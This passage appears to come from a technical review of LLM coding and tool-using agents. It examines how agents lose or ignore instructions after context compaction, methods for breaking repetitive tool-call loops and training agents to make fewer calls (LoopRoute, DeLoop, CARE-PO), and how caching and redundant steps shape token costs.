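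*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the way a user arrives at a specification affects the result. For each of five programming tasks, it used several histories that ended in the same requirements. One history stated the requirements once. Others repeated them, spread them over several messages, replaced an earlier rule, or cancelled a temporary one. In one task, for example, the final rule is that a program must raise an error if a required password is missing, and in one history the user first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces that request. The agent saw the whole history before it began, so earlier code could not influence it.

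Across 14 combinations of model and harness, the average success rate was 78.8% for the direct request and 78.7% for the four other histories. But of 100 sets of runs in which the direct request succeeded, 35 failed on at least one of the other histories. Wu and colleagues conclude that a stable average can hide sensitivity to the history.

Chance could produce a similar figure. An agent that fails at random 10% of the time has a 34% chance of failing at least once in four further attempts, even if the prompt never changes. Repeating the direct request four more times would have shown how much of the 35% was ordinary variation. There is also little evidence that outdated rules were the cause. Repeated requirements, where nothing was outdated, led to 19 failures, while replaced rules led to 8 and cancelled ones to 13. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not identify a mechanism.

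They suggest that agents keep a ledger marking each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, but have not tested it. An evaluator can already check whether an outdated instruction affected a single session by deleting the old version from the history and running the agent again.

### Did the agent ignore it?

If the current instruction was in the context, the remaining possibility is that the agent did not follow it. McMillan's study, which is mainly about this case, covers 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions in two software projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. McMillan varied the length of the configuration file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the "// @tracked" rule, the number of files, and whether another file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. For example, compliance was 60.0% with the shortest file and 64.0% with the longest. For position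 and number of files, the study could not rule out differences smaller than about six percentage points.

Compliance fell within sessions, and each additional function was associated with 5.6% lower odds of compliance (an odds ratio of 0.944). Odds are the probability of complying divided by the probability of not complying, so a 5.6% drop in odds is not a drop of 5.6 percentage points in the compliance rate. If compliance starts at 70%, it would be about 69% after one more function and about 57% after ten more.

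That average combines very different patterns. The table gives the change in odds for the three tasks with many functions, then compliance in interface component files only, at three stages of a session.

| Task | Change in odds per function | Functions 1–3 | Functions 4–15 | Functions 16–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a login system | +0.5% (not significant) | 90% | 55% | 84% |
| Rework a sidebar | −4.5% | 66% | 35% | 24% |
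| Build a dashboard | −16.9% | 98% | 66% | 14% |

Compliance over all files fell early and partly recovered late in the session. Much of the recovery occurred because page and layout files, where compliance stayed high, made up a larger share of the later work. An evaluator who looked only at the overall curve could mistake the recovery for the agent remembering the rule.

In runs where the agent omitted the required comment at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. McMillan suggests that early omissions like these may mean the agent never picked up the instruction, while later ones suggest that its effect gradually weakened. Timing alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because an agent with a constant 17% chance of omitting the comment would also typically first omit it at the fourth function. After their first omission, agents still complied in 55%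 of functions. The comment was never seen in runs without the rule, so agents that resumed using it must have received the rule.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so the finding needs independent replication. The trend was in the same direction in the second project and with Opus 4.6. The study does not show why the decline happened. The agent may have been copying its own omissions, as the trading simulations suggest, or the later functions may have differed from the earlier ones. Each session was a response to a single prompt, so the figures may not apply to long conversations with compaction.

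### Commitment drift and binding drift

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* names two of these failures. An airline agent shows commitment drift if it has lost the request to cancel booking A. It shows binding drift if it still has the request in its prompt but fails to connect the goal with the right object and cancels booking B. Restating the request could help with commitment drift, but a program that checks the booking number is more likely to help with binding drift.

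The evidence for the split comes from an agent that plays puzzle games while ordinary code stores its plan. When the experimenter removed the stored plan, the rate at which the agent abandoned it rose from 0 to 1, while the rate of actions aimed at the wrong object stayed at 0. The rise is limited evidence because the program scored the agent against a plan it could no longer see and was therefore unlikely to follow. The result also comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the score was defined for only two of the three runs without the plan.

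The experiment produced no matching result for binding drift. Removing the feature meant to prevent it changed nothing, because other code still controlled which object each action hit. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs. Distinguishing the two failures is useful for choosing what to test, but the experiment does not show that they occur separately in ordinary agents.

### Replaying the session from a fork

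Finding that an instruction was missing does not prove that its absence caused the failure. To test that, the evaluator can go back to a point before the failure and change one thing at a time:

1. Find the first wrong step and the last compaction or other suspect event before it. Save or rebuild the history, files and database exactly as they were just before that event. Use a copy of the database, or a replayed cancellation will cancel a real booking.
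2. Write down what counts as following the instruction before starting any runs.
3. Continue from the saved point many times in three versions: with compaction as it originally happened, with the same compaction but the instruction restored afterwards, and with the full history.
4. Score the runs without knowing which version each came from, and compare the rates.

| Original compaction | Instruction restored | Full history | Most likely explanation |
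|---|---|---|---|
| Often fails | Rarely fails | Rarely fails | Compaction removed the instruction |
| Often fails | Often fails | Rarely fails | Compaction removed something else, such as an earlier decision |
| Often fails | Rarely fails | Often fails | The instruction had lost influence in the long history, and repeating it helps |
| Often fails | Often fails | Often fails | The agent does not follow the instruction or applies it to the wrong object |
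| Rarely fails | Rarely fails | Rarely fails | The original failure was an unlucky run |

A restored instruction is more recent and prominent than the original. If restoring it works, some of the benefit may come from its position, so the instruction is also worth testing inside the summary, where the compactor could have put it.

Wang and colleagues add a version that never had the instruction, because an agent may do the right thing without being told. They measure how much of the instruction's effect survives compaction as

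$$\text{effective retention} = \frac{c_{\text{compacted}} - c_{\text{without}}}{c_{\text{restored}} - c_{\text{without}}},$$

where each $c$ is a rate of compliance. Suppose the airline agent asks before cancelling in 20% of runs without the instruction, 34% after compaction and 90% with the instruction restored. Effective retention is then 0.14/0.70, or 0.2, so compaction has removed four-fifths of the effect.

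The scorer also needs checking. Woolford and Suzuki removed words that could identify the compaction method and had three instances of Claude Opus score each run. All three agreed on every run in the main comparisons. When they later tried GPT-6 Luna as the scorer, it matched the original scores in only 237 of 305 cases because it had skipped the hidden folders that contained most of the code.

An experiment with few runs can easily miss a real effect. Woolford and Suzuki chose 35 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 40% and 70%. In the inbox experiment, restoring the constraint reduced violations from 30% to 13%. With 20 runs of each version, those rates would give about six violations without the restored constraint and three with it, a difference that chance could easily produce (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.45).

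## Interrupting loops and training agents to make fewer calls

A developer who knows which calls an agent wastes can interrupt the agent, train it to avoid those calls, or remove old results from its context. Instructions alone are less effective against wasted calls than against goal drift, which a stronger goal prompt reduced in the trading simulations. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt of a 9-billion-parameter model, the model made 2.9% more calls and solved fewer tasks.

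### Warning an agent that it is stuck

Small models also respond poorly to warnings. *CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer from screenshots. When a detector found a loop, the harness added a written reflection on the problem to the prompt, but an agent running Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B then repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time. The result may not hold for large reasoning models, since Lee and Choi say that such feedback works well with them.

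Their alternative is to have the model propose four next actions, discard any that match the loop, and let it choose from the rest. In repetitive states, all four proposals were different 47.7% of the time and identical only 8.4% of the time, so another action was often available. Qwen3-VL-8B, the only model tested with this remedy alone, went from 32.8% to 34.8% success on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, which is a small gain given that results varied by about a point between trials.

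### LoopRoute: passing control to a stronger model

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, bring in a second model when the first gets stuck. Their system, LoopRoute, normally leaves decisions to Jev, a fast, cheap model that scores a list of permitted actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. The harness applies this rule at every step:

1. It summarises the current state from what the agent can observe, such as its location, what it is carrying, the facts it has confirmed and the actions available. It leaves out the history and the step number, which change even in a loop.
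2. Jev proposes an action, and the harness counts how often the agent has already taken that action in that state.
3. If the count is below two, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the harness blocks it, and a large language model chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes.

In one household task, the agent had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. Jev put it in uncooled, then kept opening, closing and examining the microwave. When Jev proposed examining the closed microwave for the third time, the language model took over, opened it and took the tomato out. Jev then finished the task at step 34, whereas without help it used up all 100 steps.

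Because the rule matches states as well as actions, an agent can reread a file after every edit without triggering it. The retry in the airline run would also go ahead, since it is only the second attempt. An agent that polls a pending payment would trigger the rule on its third check, but this would only send a query to the stronger model, which could keep waiting.

The table shows success rates on three sets of text-based tasks. The last two columns are averages over seven language models.

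| Tasks | Jev alone | Jev, repeats blocked | Jev with LoopRoute | Language model throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 77.6% | 88.8% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| MapReader (navigation) | 39.0% | 62.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| TextWorld (cooking) | 54.0% | 66.0% | 84.1% | 94.3% |

LoopRoute cut average cost by 31% to 71%, depending on the tasks, compared with using the language model throughout. It reduced both time and cost in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Qwen3.8-Flash on MapReader, where the language model was already cheap.

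The third column of the table shows the better of two controls that blocked repeated actions and made Jev choose something else. On MapReader, both controls cut the number of actions beyond the limit from 5,462 to about 40, while LoopRoute left 282. But LoopRoute solved far more tasks, so a developer who chose by repeat counts would have picked a less effective remedy.

The timing of the language model's help also seems to matter. Yu and colleagues compared LoopRoute with a version that called the language model at random times, about as often. LoopRoute solved 99% of the MapReader tasks, and the random version solved 74%. But the random version returned control after one action instead of two, so the length of the help may explain some of the difference.

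LoopRoute cannot undo a mistake that ends the task before any repetition occurs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking tasks alone but only 83 when it shared control with Jev. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev. An airline agent that cancels the wrong booking on its first attempt would never trigger the rule. These benchmarks provide a list of permitted actions and a clear description of the state. In a customer-service system, someone would have to decide which fields count as the state and leave out any timestamps.

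### DeLoop: learning from repeated calls

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains the agent to stop repeating itself. It defines a single duplicate call as a loop, so the airline run would count as looping because of call 4.

Each duplicate provides a training example without a judge or a known answer. The method uses the history just before the duplicate as the context ($x$), the duplicate as the rejected action ($y^-$), and the first later action that is different and not itself a duplicate as the preferred action ($y^+$). In the airline run, the history would end after call 3, the rejected action would be the second lookup of booking A, and the preferred action would be reading the cancellation policy.

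The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of an action under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the preferred action becomes more likely relative to the duplicate.

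This procedure does not check whether the preferred action was useful. If the airline agent had searched for flights right after call 4, DeLoop would have trained it to prefer that off-topic search.

The main tests used CodeGym, where agents solve tasks through many tool calls, and the harness summarised the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Runs with a duplicate, before → after | Success, before → after |
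|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% → 6.1% | 25.1% → 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reduced by a factor of 3.5 | 45.1% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% → 12.9% | 37.7% → 44.8% |

After training, the 8B model took 4.67 steps per task, down from 15.00, but its success rate barely changed. Before training, 85% of its runs with a duplicate had failed, compared with 68% of its other runs. If the duplicates had caused that whole difference, removing nearly all of them should have raised success by several points. More likely, the model often repeated itself because it was already stuck, and training mostly made its failures shorter. The larger models did benefit, perhaps because they were better at choosing what to do with the saved steps.

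Summarising the history was a major cause of duplicates. With its full history, the untrained 8B model looped in 29.0% of runs. When Chen and colleagues also removed the record of the latest call from each of 300 histories, the model repeated that call 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when the record was present. But a better summary would not prevent every duplicate, since a quarter of the runs with summaries repeated a call that still appeared word for word in the context.

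When a harness refused exact duplicate calls and returned the earlier result, the 8B model still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, about as often as without the block. Its success rate stayed at about 25%.

DeLoop worked less well outside CodeGym. With a version of the 8B model trained on additional kinds of tasks, the loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9% in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, and from 96.5% to 83.5% in ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments. Success rates, already low, fell slightly in both. On the web-research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus, the loop rate fell from 22.4% to 1.2% and accuracy stayed the same.

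### Three forms of waste in GAIA runs

DeLoop trains only on exact repeats, but most wasteful runs also contain other kinds of waste. Ye and colleagues used a judge model to check 221 GAIA runs by Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B before designing their training method, CARE-PO. In 82.8% of the runs, the judge flagged at least one call that the agent could have left out or merged with a neighbouring call. The rates were similar for the two models, so using the larger one did not solve the problem.

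They sorted the waste into three types. The percentages are out of the 183 runs with a removable call, and a run can contain more than one type.

| Form | Example | Share of runs | Wrong answers in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing new | Confirming a fact again, or splitting one lookup into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | Making the same search and getting nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
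| Evidence gaps | Ignoring a clue and searching elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The most common form, checking a fact twice, was the least harmful because the agent has usually found the fact already, so the main loss is one call. An agent that keeps repeating calls can reach its limit of 20 before it answers. An evidence gap leaves the answer unsupported. In one run, a link to a World Bank table with the needed figures appeared in the results of six searches, but the agent never opened it. Only 5 of its 20 calls advanced the task, and it ran out of calls without answering.

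The error rates do not prove that the waste caused the wrong answers. Hard questions probably produce both more failed searches and more mistakes. Evidence gaps are also linked to errors by definition, because the agent has missed something it could have used.

### What CARE-PO rewards

CARE-PO uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns higher rewards. The reward for a run is

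$$R = V \cdot \left[1 + \lambda \tanh\left(\gamma(1-u)\right)\right].$$

The delivered value, $V$, is 1 if the run succeeds. A failed run earns a fraction of the share of the necessary evidence it found. The bracket is an efficiency factor, in which $u$ measures how much the run spent:

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B_{\text{ref}}} + (1 - \text{Cov}).$$

Adding the repeated calls to the total counts each of them against the agent twice. $B_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference budget, the number of calls the task should need. A judge model sets it before training by reducing a recorded successful run to its essential steps. The same process produces a checklist of facts that the agent must find through its tools, and $\text{Cov}$ is the share of those facts that the agent found.

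In the airline run, let the budget be the five calls of the reference solution, and suppose the agent found all the evidence. If only call 4 counts as a repeat, $u = (10+1)/5 = 2.2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the value Ye and colleagues used, and $\gamma = 1$, the efficiency factor is

$$1 + 0.5\tanh(-1.2) \approx 0.58.$$

But the reward counts any call with the same tool and arguments as a repeat, so it would also count call 7 twice, even though that retry was necessary after the network error. That raises $u$ to 2.4 and lowers the factor to about 0.56. The penalty is small here, but training where network errors are common could discourage sensible retries.

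A successful run with exactly five calls, full evidence and no repeats has $u = 1$ and a factor of 1. Suppose the agent skips the policy check, and the checklist contains three facts: the customer's bookings, the details of A and the refund rule. Then $u = 4/5 + 1/3 = 1.13$ and the factor falls to 0.93. Skipping the check improved the run-length score, but it lowers this reward. Ye and colleagues discard training tasks whose checklist has more items than the budget has calls, so that a missing fact always raises $u$ by at least as much as the call needed to find it.

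The bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5, and the credit for evidence is small enough that no failed run can score higher than a successful one, however few calls it makes.

The penalty for each call depends on $\gamma$. During training, some attempts have a low-effort tag in the prompt ($\gamma = 1.5$) and others have a high-effort tag ($\gamma = 0.67$). Near the budget, the penalty for an extra call is 2.25 times as large at low effort as at high effort. After training, users can choose the effort level by changing the tag.

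### How an agent learns to make no calls

An efficiency reward that penalises calls too heavily can teach an agent to stop using its tools. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and each call deducts 0.1. On some question, the agent is right 60% of the time if it makes five searches and 20% of the time if it guesses from memory. Searching earns $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$ on average and guessing earns 0.2, so training favours guessing.

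CARE-PO instead rewards searching more than guessing. If the budget is five calls and the searches find all the evidence, searching earns at least 0.6. A correct guess with no calls has $u = 0 + 1 = 1$, so its factor is also 1 and it earns 0.2.

The training algorithm can make the problem worse. CARE-PO and the rival method OTC-PO both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and learns from how each attempt compares with the group's average. OTC-PO measures efficiency against the correct attempt with the fewest calls in the group. That minimum falls as the agent makes fewer calls, and a lucky guess can lower it to zero. Once none of the attempts includes a call, comparing them provides no evidence that a call would have helped.

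CARE-PO keeps its budget fixed throughout training and adds a recorded successful run to each group of eight attempts. If all eight fail without gathering evidence, the recorded run raises the average score, so the failures fall below the average and the model learns to avoid them.

With the 27B model, OTC-PO's average fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps. In a longer repeat, it again stopped making calls, and its success rate in training also fell. CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls in the longer test, and fewer than 1% of attempts made none. OTC-PO did not collapse in this way with the 4B and 9B models. It is unclear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse, because Ye and colleagues did not test the fixed budget or the recorded run separately. When they removed the evidence term from $u$ with the 9B model, it made slightly more calls, and the extra calls were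 all in runs with wrong answers.

### Results for three model sizes

On GAIA, the trained models made fewer calls than the original model and, in five of six cases, solved more tasks. The table gives the success rate followed by the average number of calls.

| Model | Original | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.5% / 8.27 | 31.9% / 5.01 | 31.9% / 7.60 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.2% / 8.26 | 39.8% / 3.42 | 43.8% / 4.44 |
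| Qwen3.5-27B | 51.3% / 10.66 | 57.4% / 5.20 | 54.7% / 6.12 |

The 27B model succeeded more often at low effort than at high effort, so the high setting does not reliably improve success. The tags had little effect without training. On the original 9B model, the low-effort tag reduced calls by 1.25 and success by 3.2 points, whereas the trained model made 4.84 fewer calls and lost 0.4 points.

More than half of the 9B model's reduction in calls at low effort came from runs that had previously reached the 20-call limit and almost always ended in a wrong answer. The share of runs reaching the limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%. The judge classed 58% of the removed calls as repeats, 20% as adding nothing, and 21% as necessary. The same training could therefore do more harm on easier questions with fewer wasted calls.

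That may be what happened on four other question sets, where most questions need only two pieces of information. The 27B model's success rate did not change significantly. The 4B model's success rate did not fall significantly, and at high effort it rose on three of the four sets. The 9B model succeeded less often on all four sets at both effort levels. On one of them, 2Wiki, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 70.4% at high effort and to 63.2% at low effort.

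The 9B model had also cut its calls the most, to 23% of the original number at low effort, compared with 35% for the 27B model and 48% for the 4B model. On another set, Bamboogle, the 9B model averaged 0.5 calls per question, so it must have answered at least half the questions without a tool. A method that avoids the collapse during training can still come close to it on new tasks.

All of these tests used questions whose answers a program could check, and every training task needed a recorded successful run. A company would have to produce checkable answers and successful runs for its own tasks before using CARE-PO on a customer-service agent.

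### Trimming old results from the context

Preventing a useless call keeps the call and its result out of later prompts. The harness can also remove the result after the call is made, but this often uses more resources than it saves.

The reason is prompt caching. Providers charge much less for the part of a prompt that is identical to the start of the previous one, often a tenth of the normal price or less. If the harness changes an old result, everything after it no longer matches, and the provider charges the full price for that text once more. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate that a deletion pays only if

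$$R\,c\,D > (1-c)\,S,$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens deleted, $S$ the number that follow them, $R$ the number of remaining queries, and $c$ the price of a cached token relative to a new one. (They write $B$ for $D$.) In their example, the harness deletes 1,000 tokens that 5,000 others follow, and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Each later query saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens, but the deletion costs 4,500 at once, so it takes 45 more queries to break even.

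Two studies tested the effect in coding agents. Yang and colleagues kept the latest ten tool outputs and replaced older ones with a placeholder. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 ways of deleting material, including removing every tool output once it was two turns old.

| Outputs kept | Agent or model | Cost change, no cache discount | Cost change, cached tokens at a tenth |
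|---|---|---|---|
| Latest ten | Qwen3.6-27B | −19% | +116% |
| Latest ten | Qwen3-Coder | −25% | +87% |
| Last two turns | Mini-SWE-agent | −29% | +20% |
| Last two turns | Trae agent | +1% | +67% |

Trimming can also create redundant calls. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues sometimes deleted a random selection of outputs, which allowed a fair comparison with the ones they kept. Agents fetched the deleted outputs again 1.5 to five times as often as the retained ones. When the harness removed all outputs after two turns, the Trae agent's typical run became 73% longer, although it solved nearly as many tasks (70 out of 100, against an average of 74.6). An evaluator who saw only the extra calls might blame the model for calls that the harness caused.

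When all tool output was deleted before the Trae agent could read it, the agent solved none of the 100 tasks. Deleting old reasoning did not significantly reduce the success rate.

A harness can avoid breaking the cache by shortening each result before the model first sees it. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, tested this in Claude Code on 103 programming tasks, with 712 runs for each setup. Their most aggressive compressor removed 38.4% of the tool-output tokens, but the billed cost rose by 6.8% (95% interval 2.8% to 11.3%). The success rate did not fall measurably.

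Tool outputs accounted for about 3.3% of the cost, so removing 38.4% of them could save only about 1.3%. The agent also took slightly more turns, an average of 4.69 rather than 4.46, and each turn resends the whole context. Weinberger and Hozez suggest that additional searching and testing may have cancelled out the saving, but they did not establish this. Another compression tool raised costs by 48.4% even though the agent took fewer turns, so the number of turns cannot fully explain the changes in cost.

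Those runs were short, and trimming can save more in long ones. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that rereading cached text accounts for a larger share of the cost as the context grows, reaching 53% in one set of runs and 73% in another. Yang and colleagues' formula also predicts greater savings from removing large blocks early in a long run. When they trimmed only where the formula predicted a saving, the cost fell by 13% for GLM-4.7-Flash, whose runs are long, even with cached tokens at a tenth of the full price. The cost still rose by 2% to 3% for Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3-Coder.

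The effect also depends on the agent. Lu, Chen and colleagues (*Where Do the Tokens Go?*, 2026) applied the same history-compression method to four agents that search for software vulnerabilities. It reduced Codex's total bill for ten tasks from $21.43 to $15.94 with no loss of success, but raised OpenCode's from $8.58 to $11.26. Each task was run only once, so some of that difference may be chance. A developer can check whether trimming the history saves money by running the agent with and without it on the same tasks and comparing total costs, including failed runs.

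## What unnecessary steps cost, and whether they signal failure

The model rereads the whole history before each call, so an agent that makes twice as many calls reads more than twice as many tokens. To estimate the cost of redundant calls, an evaluator therefore needs to know when they occurred and how much text they returned, as well as how many there were.

### Why cost grows faster than the number of calls

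Suppose the airline agent's first prompt contains 2,000 tokens and each call adds 500, counting both the request and the result. The model reads 2,000 tokens before call 1, 2,500 before call 2 and 6,500 before call 10. For $n$ calls, the total input is

$$2{,}000\,n + 500\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

Excluding the last query, in which the model writes to the customer, the ten-call run takes 42,500 input tokens and the five-call reference solution 15,000, so twice as many calls need 2.8 times as much input. The second term grows with the square of $n$, so this ratio gets closer to four in longer runs.

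Caching lowers the cost of repeated tokens. When cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, the ten-call run, with 6,500 new tokens and 36,000 repeated ones, costs as much as 10,100 full-price tokens.

| Calls | Input tokens read | Equivalent full-price tokens with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 42,500 | 10,100 |
| 50 | 712,500 | 95,100 |
| 100 | 2,675,000 | 313,850 |

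Caching almost eliminates the extra penalty in short runs, where ten calls cost about twice as much as five. But 100 calls still cost 3.3 times as much as 50, because the cost of rereading eventually outweighs the discount.

When a wasted call comes early in a run, the model reads less history to request it but rereads its result in more of the later prompts. If every call adds 500 tokens, these effects cancel exactly. In the airline run, the model reads 3,000 tokens to request call 3, and the result adds 500 tokens to each of seven later prompts. For call 9, it reads 6,000 tokens, and the result adds 500 tokens to one later prompt. The total is 6,500 tokens in both cases.

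An early wasted call uses more tokens than a late one if it returns a lot of text. If call 3 had added 3,000 tokens, it would have used 24,000 in total, while a call 9 of the same size would have used 9,000. Timing also matters when a model requests several calls in one query. The extra call then needs no query of its own, so only its result adds to the total, and an earlier result adds more.

### Which tokens make up the bill

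*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 404 bugs that each require edits in several separate places. For each successful repair, Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, wrote an average of 141,000 tokens to the cache, read 3.62 million from it and generated 17,500. At November 2025 prices, that comes to $1.88 per repair. Cache reads account for 58% of that amount, even though reading a cached token cost a fiftieth as much as generating one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that cache reads were the largest cost for Sonnet 4.5 at every stage of a task, from planning to final checks.

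The split between input and output costs varies with the model and its prices. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) found that text generated by Kimi K3 made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51.1% of the cost. Smékal concludes that reducing the number of turns saves more than compressing the prompt. That seems right, since removing a turn avoids both generating text and rereading the context, but input still made up almost half of the cost.

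### Thirtyfold and twofold differences between runs

Bai and colleagues had eight models attempt each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified four times, using the OpenHands coding agent. Two runs on the same task could differ by a factor of up to 30 in total tokens. On average, the most expensive of a model's four runs on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

The ratio of the most to the least expensive run also depends on the number of runs, so a standard deviation is better for comparing studies. Smékal ran each set-up 15 times and found a typical geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so about two-thirds of runs cost between the average divided by 1.34 and the average multiplied by 1.34. If costs are log-normally distributed with that spread, the most expensive run would typically cost 1.8 times as much as the least expensive in a set of four, and 2.8 times as much in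 a set of fifteen. The ordinary variation in the two studies is therefore similar, although they used different models and harnesses.

Even this ordinary variation makes small differences in cost hard to detect. If a new version of an agent costs 20% more than the old one on some task, and the spread is 1.34, a developer would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

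### Higher spending did not bring higher accuracy

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost to see whether extra spending helped. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. When they ranked the runs by generated tokens instead, accuracy fell back in the runs with the most tokens. Each comparison is between runs of the same model on the same problem, so differences in problem difficulty can't explain these patterns.

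The expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same files. Some repetition is expected, because a longer run has more opportunities to return to a file, and rereading a file after changing it can be sensible. But the expensive runs did not succeed more often, which suggests that the extra visits were not usually productive.

Agents also took redundant steps when they succeeded. On the 230 problems that all eight models solved, the more expensive models, such as Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4, viewed and edited files more often than GPT-5 did. About half of those views and edits were of files the model had already visited, and this redundancy raised the cost.

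Using more tokens can help if they go to the right steps, so comparing agents by token count alone can mislead. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes agents that look for the cause of faults in cloud services. When a program rather than the model chose which service to examine next, GPT-5.1's input rose from 779,000 to 1.84 million tokens per run. Its score for naming the faulty component in at least two of three runs rose from 8.6% to 86.1%.

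### Predicting the cost of a run

Models are poor at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each model inspect the code and run tests before predicting how many tokens a full attempt would take. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.39 with actual use, which accounts for about 15% of the variation. All the models tended to underestimate their use. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 also spent more than twice as much on the prediction as on the task.

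Experts' estimates of difficulty only roughly predicted token use. Of the tasks they thought would take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour.

Smékal tested whether the task description affects the cost. The experiment used one model, Kimi K3, on five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with twelve descriptions of each task, three levels of thinking effort and 15 repeats, 2,700 runs in total. Cutting a full specification to a bare user story raised the cost by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. The cost rose on every task, by 13% to 115%, but the success rate didn't change measurably.

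These extra turns show why it can be unfair to blame the agent for a long run. If a user leaves out information that the agent can find in the code, the agent has to make extra calls to find it. But more detail does not always help. At low thinking effort, the cheapest realistic description on four of the five tasks was just the output of the failing tests. Removing concrete test scenarios from the specification increased the number of turns by 7.0%, while removing its general success criteria had no measurable effect.

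None of the descriptions made costs more consistent from run to run. A trial run was more useful for prediction. Combining one $0.11 run with the pattern of costs on the other four tasks predicted the cost of a new task's remaining set-ups with a typical error of 36%, compared with 161% without the trial. A budget would still have to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover 90% of the set-ups. It is unclear how well this would work for harder tasks, because there were only five tasks and the model almost always solved four of them.

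### Failed runs usually cost more

Nashid and colleagues found that failed repairs cost 1.3 to 5.4 times as much as successful ones and took longer with every agent.

| Agent | Bugs repaired | Cost of a success | Cost of a failure | Ratio | Seconds, success / failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 27.0% | $0.49 | $0.62 | 1.26 | 335 / 451 |
| Codex | 87.4% | $0.17 | $0.30 | 1.74 | 310 / 1,332 |
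| Claude Code | 92.8% | $1.88 | $3.69 | 1.96 | 346 / 642 |
| Gemini CLI | 43.1% | $0.37 | $2.02 | 5.42 | 152 / 472 |

The ratios are not fully comparable. The costs for Gemini CLI and Qwen Code were calculated with every input token at full price. A cache discount would probably shrink Gemini's ratio, since agents reread more in longer runs. The Codex logs had no token counts, so the researchers counted the text themselves and got 92,000 input tokens per success, while the other agents processed well over a million, including cached tokens. They may have counted each message once instead of every time the harness resent it, which would understate the cost of long failures.

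Agents also wasted effort in different ways when they failed. Edits made up 43% of Gemini CLI's commands in failed runs, compared with 26% in successful ones, while tests fell from 23% in successful runs to 18% in failed ones. Claude Code searched more and edited less when it failed. Counting duplicates could miss both patterns.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on programs whose requirements changed over 5 to 15 rounds. An agent could continue only if it passed the current round. Among runs that had reached the same round, the failing ones generated 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as the passing ones. The largest ratio, at round 6, is based on only 54 failures. The comparison doesn't match runs by task or model, and the researchers say that a difficult state of the code could cause both the failure and the extra effort.

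Taking fewer turns does not necessarily mean an agent performs better. Doubao-2.0 averaged the fewest turns of the 13 agents and had the lowest score, while Kimi-K2.6 averaged the most and ranked fifth.

Costs can rise over a long project even if each stage starts a new conversation. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) had agents extend their own programs in stages, giving them the existing code but none of the earlier messages. The average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last, with no improvement in correctness. Harder requirements or increasingly messy code could explain the rise, but an accumulated message history can't.

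### Step repetition in the MAST taxonomy

MAST is a taxonomy of 14 ways in which systems of language-model agents fail. It includes step repetition, where an agent repeats earlier steps without progress, and task derailment, where it moves away from the assigned task. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* reports that these make up 15.7% and 7.4% of all labelled failures, which doesn't show how many runs contained repetition. The paper also gives shares for faults that a single agent cannot commit, such as ignoring another agent's input. The figures may therefore describe MAST's original multi-agent runs, even though the paper presents them as results for its own runs.

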